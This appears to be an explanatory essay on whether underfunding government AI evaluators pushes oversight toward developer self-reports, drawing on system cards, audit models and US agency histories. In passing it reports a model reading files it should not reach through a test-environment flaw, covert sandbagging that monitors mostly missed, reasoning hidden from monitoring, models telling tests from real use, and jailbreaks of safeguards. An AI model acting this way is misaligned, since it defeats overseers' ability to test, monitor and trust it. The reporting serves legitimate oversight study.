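# Does underfunding government AI evaluators push oversight toward reliance on developer self-reports?

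## What it means to rely on a developer's own reports

A government evaluator is a public body that tests artificial intelligence (AI) models or assesses their risks. The UK founded its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023, the US Commerce Department runs a testing centre called CAISI, and the European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU AI Act. These bodies deal mainly with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models available. A few companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these models.

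A developer self-report is a statement about a model's capabilities, risks or safeguards that is based on tests the developer ran and chose to disclose. Governments rely on these reports to different degrees. Several causes could produce this reliance. A common and plausible explanation is that an evaluator that can't afford to run its own tests has to rely on the developer's.

### How a frontier model is checked

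Before release, developers run capability tests, which measure what a model can do in areas where skill could cause serious harm, such as virology or hacking. Testers give the model a set of problems, score its answers and compare the score with a threshold, often the performance of human experts. In a typical example from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI gave Astra 322 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments from SecureBio, a non-profit research organisation. Thirty-six virologists had averaged 22.1 per cent on them. OpenAI set its threshold at 31 per cent, its estimate of what an expert at the 80th percentile would score, and Astra scored 55.78 per cent.

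Such results depend on choices the developer makes. In a 60-question test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 63.33 per cent against a threshold of 80 per cent. It refused many of the questions but may have been able to answer them, so OpenAI also calculated a score that counted every refusal as a success, which came to 90 per cent. OpenAI published both scores and took the cautious reading, but a reader who saw only the lower one would have concluded that Astra fell below the threshold.

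Safeguard testers look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. OpenAI hired or partnered with four private organisations to attack Astra's safeguards, and they found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. But SC Media reported that UK AISI needed only a few hours to develop a jailbreak for some hacking-related queries to another developer's model, Anthropic's Fable.

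The developer then publishes a system card, a technical report on how it built, tested and released the model. Most self-reports reach governments and the public in this form. A card can contain unwelcome findings. In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic disclosed that an outside partner had seen the model exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it should not have reached. Anthropic itself rated the severity as low. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by researchers at a Norwegian centre, compares cards from several developers on whether outsiders can check such statements. The researchers did not test the models themselves.

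Checking continues after release, but the developer does most of it. OpenAI monitors how people use Astra, and it corrected some of the card's health-related scores 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the test. Outsiders see less of this phase. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) described third-party assessments as one-off snapshots and noted that companies often update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess them.

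### A scale of dependence

Governments can trust a developer's system card, run every test themselves, or choose something in between. The arrangements below are ordered from most to least dependent on the developer, based on who runs the test, who pays for it and who controls access to the model.

1. The developer tests and reports. OpenAI's own specialists had Astra attack a widely used, hardened browser. The model had a working exploit after 29 hours, against a version that lacked some protections, and after 12 more hours it had one for the official release. OpenAI withheld the product's name and the method for security reasons, so a reader has little means of checking the result.

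2. The government reviews what the developer reports. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the company previewed that model's capabilities to the US government before launch and, at the government's request, first released it only to a small group of partners. Officials influenced the release. To the extent that they worked from OpenAI's presentation, their evidence was still a self-report.

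3. An auditor whom the developer pays does the checking. Under an Illinois law, SB 315, large frontier developers must retain a third party every year to audit their compliance, as Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, explained. The auditor brings a separate judgement, but the developer is the client. An audit of compliance may also involve no fresh test of a model.

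4. A contractor whom the state pays does the testing. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model on its behalf. The contractor then answers to the public body, which still needs enough expertise to specify the work and judge the result.

5. The state tests, with access that the developer grants. UK AISI tested Astra before release and found that the model could do far more mathematics than its predecessor without writing out its reasoning, an ability that could help it evade monitoring. OpenAI published a summary of those findings in its own system card.

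6. The state tests, with access that it can compel. The clearest cases lie outside AI. Charnock and colleagues pointed to US laws on on-site inspection in nuclear power, banking and meat production, where a firm cannot turn the inspector away and carry on as before. The EU AI Act gives the Commission a power to request access to general-purpose models, with fines for refusal.

A government can use several of these arrangements at once, even for a single model. The scale also measures control and is a poor guide to quality. In March 2026, one employee of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring from inside the company and found several unknown vulnerabilities. A state tester who can only send queries to a finished model would probably have missed them. Brundage and colleagues proposed a separate scale for quality, the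 AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, an auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, which is not yet feasible, the auditor could rule out material deception.

Some difficulties affect every tester on the scale, and would affect even a public body with ample money. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform covertly, its monitors mostly failed to notice.

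### What counts as underfunding

In the plainest sense, an evaluator is underfunded if it cannot pay for the work that a law or a minister has given it. This sense is closest to the causal claim, since it bears directly on whether tests happen, but it is hard to measure because an instruction to evaluate frontier models does not specify how many models to test or how thoroughly.

It is easier to compare government evaluators' funding than to judge whether it is adequate. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) relayed Bloomberg's description of UK AISI as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. That would put it ahead of CAISI, but the ranking doesn't show whether even UK AISI has enough money.

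A third comparison is between the evaluator and the industry it checks. OpenAI estimated that one portion of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra took computing equivalent to 200,000 hours on a single Nvidia A100 chip, or nearly 23 years. The estimate leaves out the computing that the attacking models used. Few public bodies could match this for each new model. They may not need to, since an evaluator that spot-checks a developer's claims can spend much less than one that repeats all the work, just as a financial auditor spends less than the client's accounts department. How much funding is enough therefore depends on how much a government wants to rely on developers' own reports.

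The same body can do well on one of these measures and poorly on another. UK AISI leads its peers, yet it did not finish testing how Astra's monitoring-related abilities play out when the model acts as an agent, and it cited limited testing time as a constraint on its analysis. A staff shortage or late access to the model could explain this.

The amount Congress authorises for an evaluator is weak evidence of what the evaluator can do, because Congress normally funds a federal body in two steps. An authorisation is a law that permits a sum to be spent, and it often sets out the body's duties as well. An appropriation is a separate law, usually annual, that provides the money. If Congress authorises $50 million a year for a testing centre but appropriates $10 million, the centre has $10 million to spend on duties that legislators may have written with the larger sum in mind. Without an appropriation,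 the authorisation pays for no tests. Congress may also appropriate a lump sum to a parent agency and let officials divide it, in which case the centre's share may not appear in any statute.

### The causal claim and its rivals

The claim is that less money leads to fewer public tests, and that fewer public tests lead officials to put more weight on self-reports. If this is right, a government that had given its evaluator more money, with the same laws, access, pay rules and political aims, would have relied less on developers' self-reports.

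Underfunding does not necessarily increase reliance on developers' self-reports. An underfunded evaluator might keep up its testing if developers supply free computing time. Officials who lose government tests might turn to third-party evaluators or decide without test evidence, and oversight would then shrink without relying more on self-reports. The best evidence that underfunding does increase this reliance would be a budget cut unrelated to AI policy, such as one across all departments, followed by fewer tests and by official decisions that cite system cards more often.

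A lack of legal powers could also explain why evaluators rely on developers' reports. An evaluator that cannot demand information, penalise false statements or block a release depends on developers however much money it has. Bengio and colleagues found that most risk-management initiatives were still voluntary, although a few jurisdictions had begun to write some practices into law. If a lack of powers explains the reliance, it should fall after a legislature grants them, even if the evaluator's budget stays flat. If an evaluator gained powers but did not use them because it lacked the money, that would support the underfunding explanation.

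Control over access to models is a related explanation, but it is separate from underfunding because developers can open their models voluntarily and other governments can interfere. Developers keep discretion over access in their own policies. Charnock and colleagues quoted Anthropic's commitment to external evaluation "as appropriate" and OpenAI's to third-party evaluation "when available and feasible". Evidence for this explanation would be testing that starts and stops as permission is given or withdrawn, while the evaluator's budget stays the same.

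Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to UK AISI, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. OpenAI released Astra two days later, after UK AISI had tested it. The institute's budget is a poor explanation for the difference, though Anthropic has not given its reasons. Later that month, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let US officials check new models before UK testers saw them. It had dropped the request by 12 October. The UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was confident that testing would continue but would not promise that the arrangement was permanent, given the country's reliance on foreign technology.

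Hiring could also be the bottleneck. Brundage and colleagues argued that most governments struggle to build and retain the necessary expertise at scale. If public pay scales are the reason, a larger budget may go unspent. This explanation would be more likely if posts stayed vacant for a long time while funds went unspent, or if testing rose after a government relaxed its pay rules without raising the total budget. If a body fills its new posts at existing salaries as soon as money arrives, the constraint was money.

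The hardest alternative explanation to rule out is that an earlier political choice led to both the underfunding and the reliance on self-reports. A government that prefers self-regulation will tend to give its evaluator little money and also to accept developers' reports, even if neither causes the other. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in The Straits Times, described President Trump as having repeatedly dismissed calls for binding safety requirements. That position appeared to be shifting by October 2026, when his AI task force said that developers must report security incidents. Even under that firmer rule, the information comes from the developer, so a tougher government may end up with more self-reports.

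A government can prefer private checking and still care about safety. Brundage and colleagues favoured mainly private auditing under public supervision, partly because it keeps power over AI oversight from concentrating in one institution. Timing can help show whether reliance on self-reports results from political choice or lack of money. If officials committed to self-regulation before they set the evaluator's budget, and extra funds later changed nothing, political choice is the better explanation. If a government wanted public tests, lost the money for them and only then relied on system cards, that would be evidence that funding matters in its own right.

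## What theories of enforcement and delegation predict

Tax offices, environmental agencies and food inspectors cannot afford to check everything, so they have to decide how far to trust what firms report about themselves. Economists and political scientists have modeled that decision. In some models, extra money makes firms more honest only if the regulator can also punish them. In others, the budget is itself a product of politics, which complicates any claim that underfunding causes reliance on self-reports.

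### A simple audit model

Suppose a government evaluator has a testing budget B and each test costs c. If developers release N models a year, the evaluator can test a share p = B/(cN) of them, up to a maximum of 100 per cent. One developer knows its model has a problem, such as a weak safeguard, and has to decide whether to report it. Reporting the problem would cost D in delays, repairs and lost sales. Concealing it costs nothing unless the evaluator tests the model, finds the problem and imposes a penalty F. The expected cost of concealment is therefore pF, and the developer reports the problem only if pF is greater than D.

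The figures in this example are invented. Developers release 40 models a year, a test costs $0.5 million, the penalty for concealment is $50 million and disclosure costs $15 million.

| Budget | Models tested | Share tested | Expected penalty | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | 8 | 20% | $10 million | Conceal |
| $6 million | 12 | 30% | $15 million | Either |
| $12 million | 24 | 60% | $30 million | Disclose |
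| $20 million | 40 | 100% | $50 million | Disclose |

Developers disclose once the budget rises above the $6 million threshold. A cut from $12 million to $8 million would not change their behaviour, and neither would a rise from $2 million to $4 million. Real developers have different disclosure costs, so disclosure would change more gradually with the budget. The threshold also depends on the penalty, F. Doubling F to $100 million would lower the threshold to $3 million, so a government can partly make up for a small budget with heavier fines.

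Now suppose the evaluator has no power to punish, so F is zero. The expected penalty is then zero even with $20 million, which pays for a test of every model, so no budget changes what developers disclose. With $12 million, however, the evaluator can still test 24 models itself and depend on developers for only the other 16. More funding can therefore let the evaluator replace self-reports with its own tests whether or not there is a penalty, but in this model it makes the remaining self-reports more honest only if there is one.

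Where penalties exist, a budget cut can reduce both the number of public tests and the honesty of developers' self-reports. Officials would then rely more on those reports just as they became less reliable.

### Where the model fits AI poorly

The model assumes that a test always finds the problem. If tests find only half of the problems, the expected penalty halves and the threshold doubles to $12 million. If they find fewer than 30 per cent, developers conceal their problems even when the evaluator tests every model. Tests of AI models may miss problems because, as Bengio and colleagues warned, the models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. An evaluator might need better methods before more tests would help much.

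The enforcement model also assumes that the evaluator chooses which AI systems to test. In practice, developers often control access, as when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to UK AISI. If a developer refuses a test, the chance of detection for that system is zero, whatever the evaluator's budget.

A few companies build most frontier models, so an evaluator with access might test every major release. Its budget would then determine how thoroughly it tests each one. The same arithmetic applies if p is the chance that testing uncovers the problem, but nobody knows how quickly that chance rises with spending.

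Finally, only the state punishes developers in the model, but customers, investors and journalists can also punish a developer that hides a danger. If exposure would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, the effect in the example is the same as a $50 million fine, even if F is zero. This requires the evaluator to publish its findings or let others learn of them. Reputation can also discourage disclosure, since customers may leave a developer that admits to a problem. The overall effect of reputation depends on whether customers punish concealment much more severely than the problem itself.

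### Why self-reporting can save money

A government that relies on self-reports may be spending its money well. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, showed that an authority can get the same deterrence at lower cost if it lets offenders report themselves. In their model, the authority examines people with probability p, and an offender it catches pays a penalty s. Offenders can instead confess and pay a smaller but certain sum, r. They confess if r is no greater than ps, the penalty they would expect if they kept quiet. If the authority sets r equal to ps, the expected penalty stays the same, so the same people break the rule. The authority saves money because it no longer examines those who confess.

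In the invented example, suppose ten of the 40 models have problems and the evaluator tests 60 per cent of models. Without self-reporting, it tests 24 models for $12 million. If developers report all ten problems, the evaluator can test 60 per cent of the other 30 models, or 18 models, for $9 million. A developer that hid a problem would still face a 60 per cent chance of a test.

These savings disappear if the authority stops checking. In Kaplow and Shavell's best scheme, the authority always examines some people, because nobody would confess and pay the fine without some risk of being caught. When offences differ in severity, it examines at the highest rate those who report no offence, and doesn't examine those who confess to the most serious ones. An AI evaluator that followed this logic would concentrate on models whose system cards report no serious problem, including some that report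 minor problems, in case the developers had understated them.

Kaplow and Shavell found that unreliable examinations make self-reporting more valuable by comparison. When examiners sometimes clear guilty people or accuse innocent ones, the authority has to examine more people to achieve the same deterrence, so each confession saves more money. But the errors make enforcement more expensive overall, so an evaluator cannot make up for poor tests by asking for more reports.

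Self-reporting saves much less when enforcement costs are fixed. Kaplow and Shavell gave the example of roadside police. If some drivers reported in advance that they planned to speed, the police would still need about as many officers to catch the others. Some of an AI evaluator's costs are probably fixed too, because it needs virologists, security specialists and secure computers whether it tests ten models or fifteen.

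A small fixed budget can also make each developer's decision to report a problem depend on whether other developers report theirs. Suppose the evaluator in the example has $5 million, enough for ten tests, and each of the ten models with problems comes from a different developer. If nobody reports, the evaluator spreads its tests over 40 models, the expected penalty is $12.5 million, and concealment is cheaper than disclosure. If all the others report, only 31 models are left to check, so a developer that stays silent faces an expected penalty of about $16.1 million and is better off reporting too. The same budget can therefore lead all ten developers to report or all ten to conceal.

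Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged that real offenders often stay silent. The discount for confessing may be too small, or offenders may underestimate the risk of detection. Some know they are unlikely to be caught, and some don't realize they have broken a rule. A developer can be in this last group if it has never run the test that would reveal the problem.

### Letting firms write the rules

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ayres and Braithwaite developed the idea of enforced self-regulation, which Braithwaite had proposed ten years earlier. Each firm writes rules suited to its own operations, and the state approves them, monitors compliance and punishes violations. This differs from voluntary self-regulation because a firm that breaks its own rules also breaks the law.

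Their book also described an enforcement pyramid, in which a regulator starts with persuasion and moves up to civil penalties, criminal penalties or the loss of a licence if a firm does not cooperate. According to *Brief book review* (2020), a summary of the book, gentle methods can work as long as the regulator is able and willing to use severe ones. A government evaluator that can advise a developer but cannot fine it or block a release is limited to persuasion. A larger testing budget would help it find problems but would not let it escalate.

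In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) studied a similar approach, in which the state requires firms to analyse their own risks and plan how to control them. They argued that this suits industries where regulators cannot easily measure results and where firms differ too much, or change too quickly, for uniform technical rules. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, because nobody can directly measure the chance that a model will contribute to a disaster, and developers' methods change from one release to the next.

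Coglianese and Lazer divided a firm's response to this kind of regulation into two decisions, whether to plan and whether to carry out the plan. Sometimes a firm's own interests lead it to do both, as when many companies voluntarily followed European guidelines on environmental management. In other cases the state has to require only the planning. A Massachusetts law, for example, required companies to look for ways to use fewer toxic chemicals but did not require them to act on what they found. In one survey, about 80 per cent of facilities reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified. Coglianese and Lazer expected that in most cases firms would do too little of either without government pressure. The state then has to raise the expected penalty, through better detection or harsher consequences.

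Penalties can also discourage a firm from looking for problems. In one of Coglianese and Lazer's numerical examples, planning gives a firm a 10 per cent chance of finding an improvement worth $1 million to it, an expected gain of $100,000. If planning also has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a safety measure that benefits only the public, and the regulator would force the firm to adopt it at a cost of $2 million, the firm expects to lose $100,000 and chooses not to plan. Similarly, a law that punishes AI developers for dangers they find, but does not require them to look, could lead them to test less. The audit model leaves out this effect because the developer in it already knows about the problem.

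Coglianese and Lazer found some evidence in food safety of what happens when regulators lack the capacity to check. In the 1990s, US regulators began to require food companies to identify hazards, set limits at critical points in production and keep records. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could visit fish processors only once a year, and it usually examined a single product line. In about half of those visits the line was not running, so inspectors reviewed the paperwork. Canada's regulator, which had more resources, approved fish processors' plans in advance. Coglianese and Lazer thought money appeared to explain the difference. Their comparison is brief and covers only two countries, but it fits the claim that a poorly funded regulator checks later and depends more on firms' records.

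Funding inspectors did not always make oversight effective. The US Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat and poultry plant it oversaw, but many lacked the expertise to judge whether a safety plan was well designed. Its two largest inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all the plans in their areas. When the department examined 47 plants in depth, it found significant violations in 44. Still, *Salmonella* contamination fell by between about 10 and 60 per cent, depending on the product, after the rules took effect. Coglianese and Lazer cautioned that such comparisons do not rule out other causes, which later field studies of inspection and auditing have tried to do. But the fall suggests that self-regulation may help even when the checks are weak.

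### Reliance with and without checks

It therefore matters whether officials who rely on self-reports can check them and punish false ones. A tax authority relies heavily on many taxpayers to report their own income, but it can audit returns and fine people who lie, which gives them a reason to be accurate. Officials who read a system card but cannot test the model or punish a false statement are in a much weaker position, even if they read only one card a year.

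The number of self-reports a government uses is thus a poor measure of the harm from underfunding, because a well-funded evaluator might ask for more reports than a poorly funded one, since it can verify them. A better measure is the chance that someone independent would discover a false or incomplete report, and what would then happen to the developer. A government also needs staff who understand a report well enough to know what is missing, because, as the meat inspections showed, an inspector who is present every day may still have to take the design of a safety plan on trust.

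Hiring private auditors would raise the chance of discovery without many more public staff. But Coglianese and Lazer warned that an auditor paid by the firm has some incentive to be lenient. The government has to check the auditor as well as the firm. Checking both takes less money than testing every model, but a government evaluator with almost no budget could not do it well.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

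Governments can also learn about problems from people outside the firm. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compared two ways for the US Congress to supervise federal agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems themselves. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures for citizens and interest groups to complain, then investigate the complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that fire alarms are often more efficient, so a legislature that rarely looks for problems itself may still be doing its job.

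Their theory is about legislators and agencies, but evaluators face the same choice when they oversee developers. Routine testing of new models is a patrol, while an alarm might come from a user, an independent researcher or an employee. Suppose, in the invented example, that outsiders would expose 20 per cent of concealed problems and that the evaluator could then impose the full $50 million penalty. The evaluator would need to test only five of the 40 models to bring the total chance of detection to 30 per cent, and the threshold budget would fall from $6 million to $2.5 million.

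A low budget is thus less damaging where outsiders can see what developers do. This is difficult in AI because outsiders cannot examine a model that a developer uses only internally, and a dangerous capability may have no victims until someone misuses it. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) described fire-alarm oversight as a response to something that has gone badly wrong, which is too late if the aim is to prevent a catastrophe. Employees could raise the alarm earlier, but they risk their jobs. In food safety, Coglianese and Lazer cited a critic who feared that firms would falsify records if whistleblowers had no protection.

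A developer's self-report is not a fire alarm in this sense, because people who raise alarms do not normally share the developer's interest in silence. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a similar dispute about officials. Some scholars expected agency experts to mislead legislators systematically, so that delegation amounted to abdication, while others assumed that oversight was enough to prevent this. For AI, the answer probably depends on whether officials have a source of information the developer does not control.

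### When politics comes before the budget

The models so far take the budget as given and cover only its effect on firms. But an agency also learns from its budget what politicians want. Carpenter (1996), in *Adaptive Signal Processing, Hierarchy, and Budgetary Control in Federal Regulation*, concluded that presidents and congressional committees used budget changes to control US regulators mainly by sending signals, rather than by limiting resources. Agencies with more layers of hierarchy responded more slowly, which made the budget less useful for controlling them.

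If Carpenter is right, an AI evaluator might test less after a budget cut even though it could still afford the tests, because its managers read the cut as an instruction to be less demanding. The cut would still have caused the drop in testing, but replacing the money from another source might not reverse it. Evidence for this explanation would include managers cancelling tests before the money runs out, or dropping politically sensitive work while keeping other projects that cost just as much. If managers want to continue all the tests but have to cancel the most expensive ones, a shortage of money is the better explanation. Carpenter studied established regulators, and a new evaluator with a few dozen staff may have much less room to absorb a cut.

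An agency's behaviour can also affect its budget. *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), an essay in *Regulation* on the Federal Trade Commission, argued that congressional subcommittees give larger budgets to agencies that serve the interests of legislators' constituents. An evaluator that accepts developers' reports might then receive little money because legislators never wanted it to be more active. An evaluator that antagonised an influential industry could also lose money. In either case, small budgets and reliance on self-reports would occur together, but comparing agencies would exaggerate the effect of funding on that reliance.

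The political scientists John Huber and Nolan McCarty studied whether an agency's weakness changes what legislators ask of it. They set out their theory in *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (2004) and applied it to lawmaking in a companion chapter, *Bureaucratic Capacity and Legislative Performance*. They defined capacity as an agency's ability to achieve the results it intends. Money can improve capacity, but incompetence, corruption and poor control of staff can reduce it even in a well-funded agency.

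In the chapter's model, a legislature passes a law limiting what an official may do. The official tries to carry out a policy, but the result differs from the intention by a random error, which is larger when capacity is low. If the result falls outside the law's limits, the official may be caught and punished. An official in a weak agency has less reason to try to comply than a capable one, because they may try and still miss. When the expected punishment is fairly small, doubling the range of error halves how far any law can move the official from their preferred policy.

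Legislators who expect this have to leave a weak agency more discretion, which makes a new law less valuable to them and less likely to pass. A legislature might therefore not order an evaluator to test every frontier AI model if it doubted that the evaluator could. It might pass a vague law instead, or none, and officials could use their discretion to accept developers' system cards. Huber and McCarty did not model firms' reports, so this last step is an inference from their theory.

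Their 2004 article argued that where capacity is low, politicians have little incentive to improve either the bureaucracy or the other institutions that successful policy depends on, such as courts. An evaluator could therefore remain weak because its weakness makes investment in it look wasteful. If early underfunding also persuades legislators that an evaluator could not use strong legal powers, they may never grant them. Reliance on developers would later appear to result from weak law, although the original cause was a lack of money.

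## How first budgets shaped earlier regulators and science agencies

If Huber and McCarty are right, an agency that starts out weak may stay weak, because its poor record discourages legislators from investing in it. The early histories of six US agencies only partly support this idea.

The six agencies did different jobs. The National Science Foundation (NSF) pays for research. The agency now called the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates cars, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) regulates workplaces, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) regulates household goods. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) built nuclear weapons and licensed power reactors, and the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) advised Congress. The table's dollar figures are not adjusted for inflation. Most years are US fiscal years, which ended on 30 June until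 1976.

| Agency and founding law | Money and staff | Work left to outsiders | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, 1950 | $225,000 in 1951; $3.5 million in 1952 | All laboratory research | Congress lifted a funding ceiling in 1953 and greatly increased funding after 1957 |
| NHTSA, 1966 | Spent $3 million in 1967, $40 million in 1969 | Certification of cars | Spending grew; carmakers still certify |
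| OSHA, 1970 | $7.6 million and 970 posts in 1971; $69.3 million and 1,699 posts in 1973 | Most of the first safety standards | 3,015 posts in 1980; 2,258 in 1983 |
| CPSC, 1972 | $36.6 million and 890 posts in 1975 | Drafting of standards | 978 posts in 1980; 526 in 1990; new money and powers in 2008 |
| AEC, 1946 | Inherited the wartime atomic bomb project | Operation of most laboratories and plants | Congress abolished it in 1974 |
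| OTA, 1972 | Roughly $20 million a year by the early 1990s | Parts of its studies | Congress ended its funding in 1995 |

### The National Science Foundation's small start

The *National Science Foundation Act of 1950*, which created NSF, authorised a budget of up to $500,000 for the first fiscal year and up to $15 million for each year after that. NSF gives its initial appropriation as only $225,000, although another NSF timeline lists the first budget as $151,000, possibly because it counts only what the agency spent.

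The president requested $14 million for NSF's 1952 budget, close to the ceiling. According to Physics Today, the House of Representatives cut this to $300,000, the Senate proposed $6.3 million, and the two chambers settled on $3.5 million. NSF received a quarter of the money requested but still had to support basic research, award scholarships, keep a register of scientists and evaluate the research programmes of other federal agencies. It approved its first 28 grants in February 1952.

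NSF relied on outsiders for all its laboratory work because the Act barred it from running laboratories and directed it to fund research through grants and contracts. It would have relied on them even if it had received the full $15 million.

In its budget request for 1952, NSF said that its staff, "because of its limited numbers", could not supply all the information and analysis the agency needed, so it asked for $50,000 for studies by outside groups with specialist staff. This is direct evidence that a small agency may outsource analysis because it has too few staff. But NSF would choose and pay these groups, so they resembled government contractors more than firms reporting on themselves.

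NSF's budget did not stay small. Congress removed the $15 million ceiling on its appropriations in August 1953, according to a note in the U.S. Code, while they were still well below that limit. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, Congress raised NSF's appropriation from about $40 million for 1958 to about $134 million for 1959, nearly 600 times its 1951 appropriation.

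An alarming AI incident might do the same for a government evaluator. But NSF had an advantage because universities across the country wanted its grants. An agency that inspects companies has fewer natural supporters, and the companies may lobby against it.

### Why carmakers certify their own cars

Congress passed the *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* to reduce deaths and injuries on the roads. The act made federal safety standards for cars compulsory and required officials to base the first ones on existing standards. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards, and a model can go on sale without government approval. The federal safety agency can test cars itself and can now order a recall if they fail.

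Congress wrote this arrangement into law before the agency had spent anything, and the agency still accepts manufacturers' certificates even though it has grown much larger. It spent $3 million in 1967, $19 million in 1968, $40 million in 1969 and $1.25 billion in 2023, according to OpenTheBooks, an organisation that tracks public spending. Those totals overstate what the agency can spend on checking cars, since they also cover other work, such as campaigns on seat belts and impaired driving.

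The agency's funding was less secure than its legal role. Congress had to renew the funding, while self-certification would continue unless the law changed. In March 1969, the agency's acting director testified to a House subcommittee on a bill to authorise funds for the following three years (Brenner, 1969).

Legislators may still have chosen self-certification because they doubted that any agency would have enough money to approve every model, and the order of events does not rule this out. But once the law was in place, a generous appropriation would have paid for more spot checks and left certification with the manufacturers.

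### OSHA's borrowed rules

OSHA took most of its first rules from outside bodies because Congress told it to. Section 6(a) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act gave the agency two years to adopt existing federal standards and "national consensus standards" without the usual public procedure. Organisations such as the American National Standards Institute draft consensus standards with companies and other interested parties. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Preventing Illness and Injury in the Workplace* (1985) reports that industry representatives told Congress that companies already widely accepted these standards. Congress wanted the standards to provide a minimum level of protection until OSHA could write its own.

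OSHA finished the work in two months. It adopted some trivial rules, including a ban on ice in drinking water and a required shape for toilet seats, and withdrew about 900 such provisions in 1978. Gaps in the rules were a more serious problem. A presidential task force estimated in 1976 that the machine-guarding rules covered only 15 per cent of the types of machine in use, and OSHA had still not revised them by 1984.

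Even with more money, OSHA would have had to adopt the consensus standards, although copying rules is cheaper than writing them. The Department of Labor's *George Guenther Administration, 1971-1973* shows that OSHA's managers did choose how quickly to adopt them. With more staff they might have taken longer and left out the worst provisions, but the history does not give a lack of staff as their reason for hurrying.

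OSHA issued few health standards of its own even after its budget grew. Between 1973 and 1980, its budget rose by 57 per cent after inflation and its authorised posts rose from 1,699 to 3,015. The 1971 figures are a poor baseline because that fiscal year ended about two months after the Act took effect. By the end of 1984, OSHA had issued 18 health standards of its own. It had started with exposure limits for nearly 400 toxic substances and had since adopted new or revised standards for 23. On its thirtieth anniversary, OSHA acknowledged that exposure limits from 1971 were still in force for more than 400 substances.

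Rulemaking procedure helps explain why the extra money had so little effect on the old rules. After the two-year window closed, OSHA had to publish a proposal, invite comments and prepare an economic analysis before it could change a standard. It often held a hearing too, and opponents almost always challenged major rules in court. When the private organisations updated their standards, OSHA could not simply adopt the new versions. A government that first wrote AI developers' safety thresholds into law could face the same difficulty if those thresholds were easier to adopt than to revise.

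#### Too few inspectors

Lack of money affected inspections more directly. OSHA was responsible for about five million workplaces, and according to the Department of Labor, limited resources led it to focus on catastrophic accidents and the most dangerous sites.

But OSHA's managers had also chosen to limit the hiring of federal inspectors, because they expected most states to run their own programmes. Fewer states took part than they had hoped, and OSHA could not enforce the law properly across the country. A larger budget could have paid for more inspectors, but the managers had not planned to hire them.

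After small businesses complained of harsh treatment, members of Congress introduced more than 80 bills in 1972 to limit OSHA's powers. Congress twice attached an exemption for small employers to the Labor Department's funding bill. President Nixon vetoed both bills because he objected to the amount of spending, and OSHA kept its authority over small firms largely because of this unrelated dispute.

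In 1981 the Reagan administration began its Regulatory Relief programme. According to the Department of Labor's *Thorne Auchter Administration, 1981-1984*, Auchter, OSHA's new head, was making decisions on the 1982 budget within three hours of arriving. The White House wanted less regulation, and Congress wanted to know why it should not abolish OSHA. The agency's authorised posts fell from 3,009 in 1981 to 2,354 in 1982, while Auchter encouraged more cooperation with employers. A political decision led to both the smaller staff and the gentler approach.

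The shortage of inspectors persisted. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, calculated that there was one inspector for every 1,900 workplaces in 1981 and one for every 4,300 in 2011.

#### Information that only manufacturers had

Officials sometimes depended on firms because the firms controlled the information. In the early 1970s, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research body created by the same Act that created OSHA, sent surveyors to a random sample of workplaces. They found many products labeled with a trade name, often without a list of ingredients.

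The Office of Technology Assessment reported that the institute asked manufacturers about roughly 60,000 of these products and received information on 45,000. Of those, 40 per cent contained at least one substance that OSHA regulated. The surveyors had already visited the workplaces, so more visits would not have shown what the products contained. Laboratory analysis could have supplied some of the missing information, but it was expensive. Money could therefore partly substitute for access to manufacturers' information. The same may be true for an AI evaluator that can either ask a developer how it trained a model or spend more on testing the finished product.

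### Did budget cuts push the CPSC towards voluntary standards?

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Act of 1972 gave the CPSC strong legal powers to ban dangerous products, question firms under oath and require companies to sell it products at cost for testing. The Act also authorised $55 million for the agency's first fiscal year, $59 million for the second and $64 million for the third. In that third year, 1975, the CPSC received $36.6 million, 57 per cent of the authorised amount.

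The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) had 370 compliance and enforcement posts to cover more than 2.5 million firms, or about 6,800 firms per post. GAO (1976), Congress's auditor, found that the CPSC did not know how far industry was complying with its rules. In some cases, CPSC staff had not gone back to check firms after finding hazardous products.

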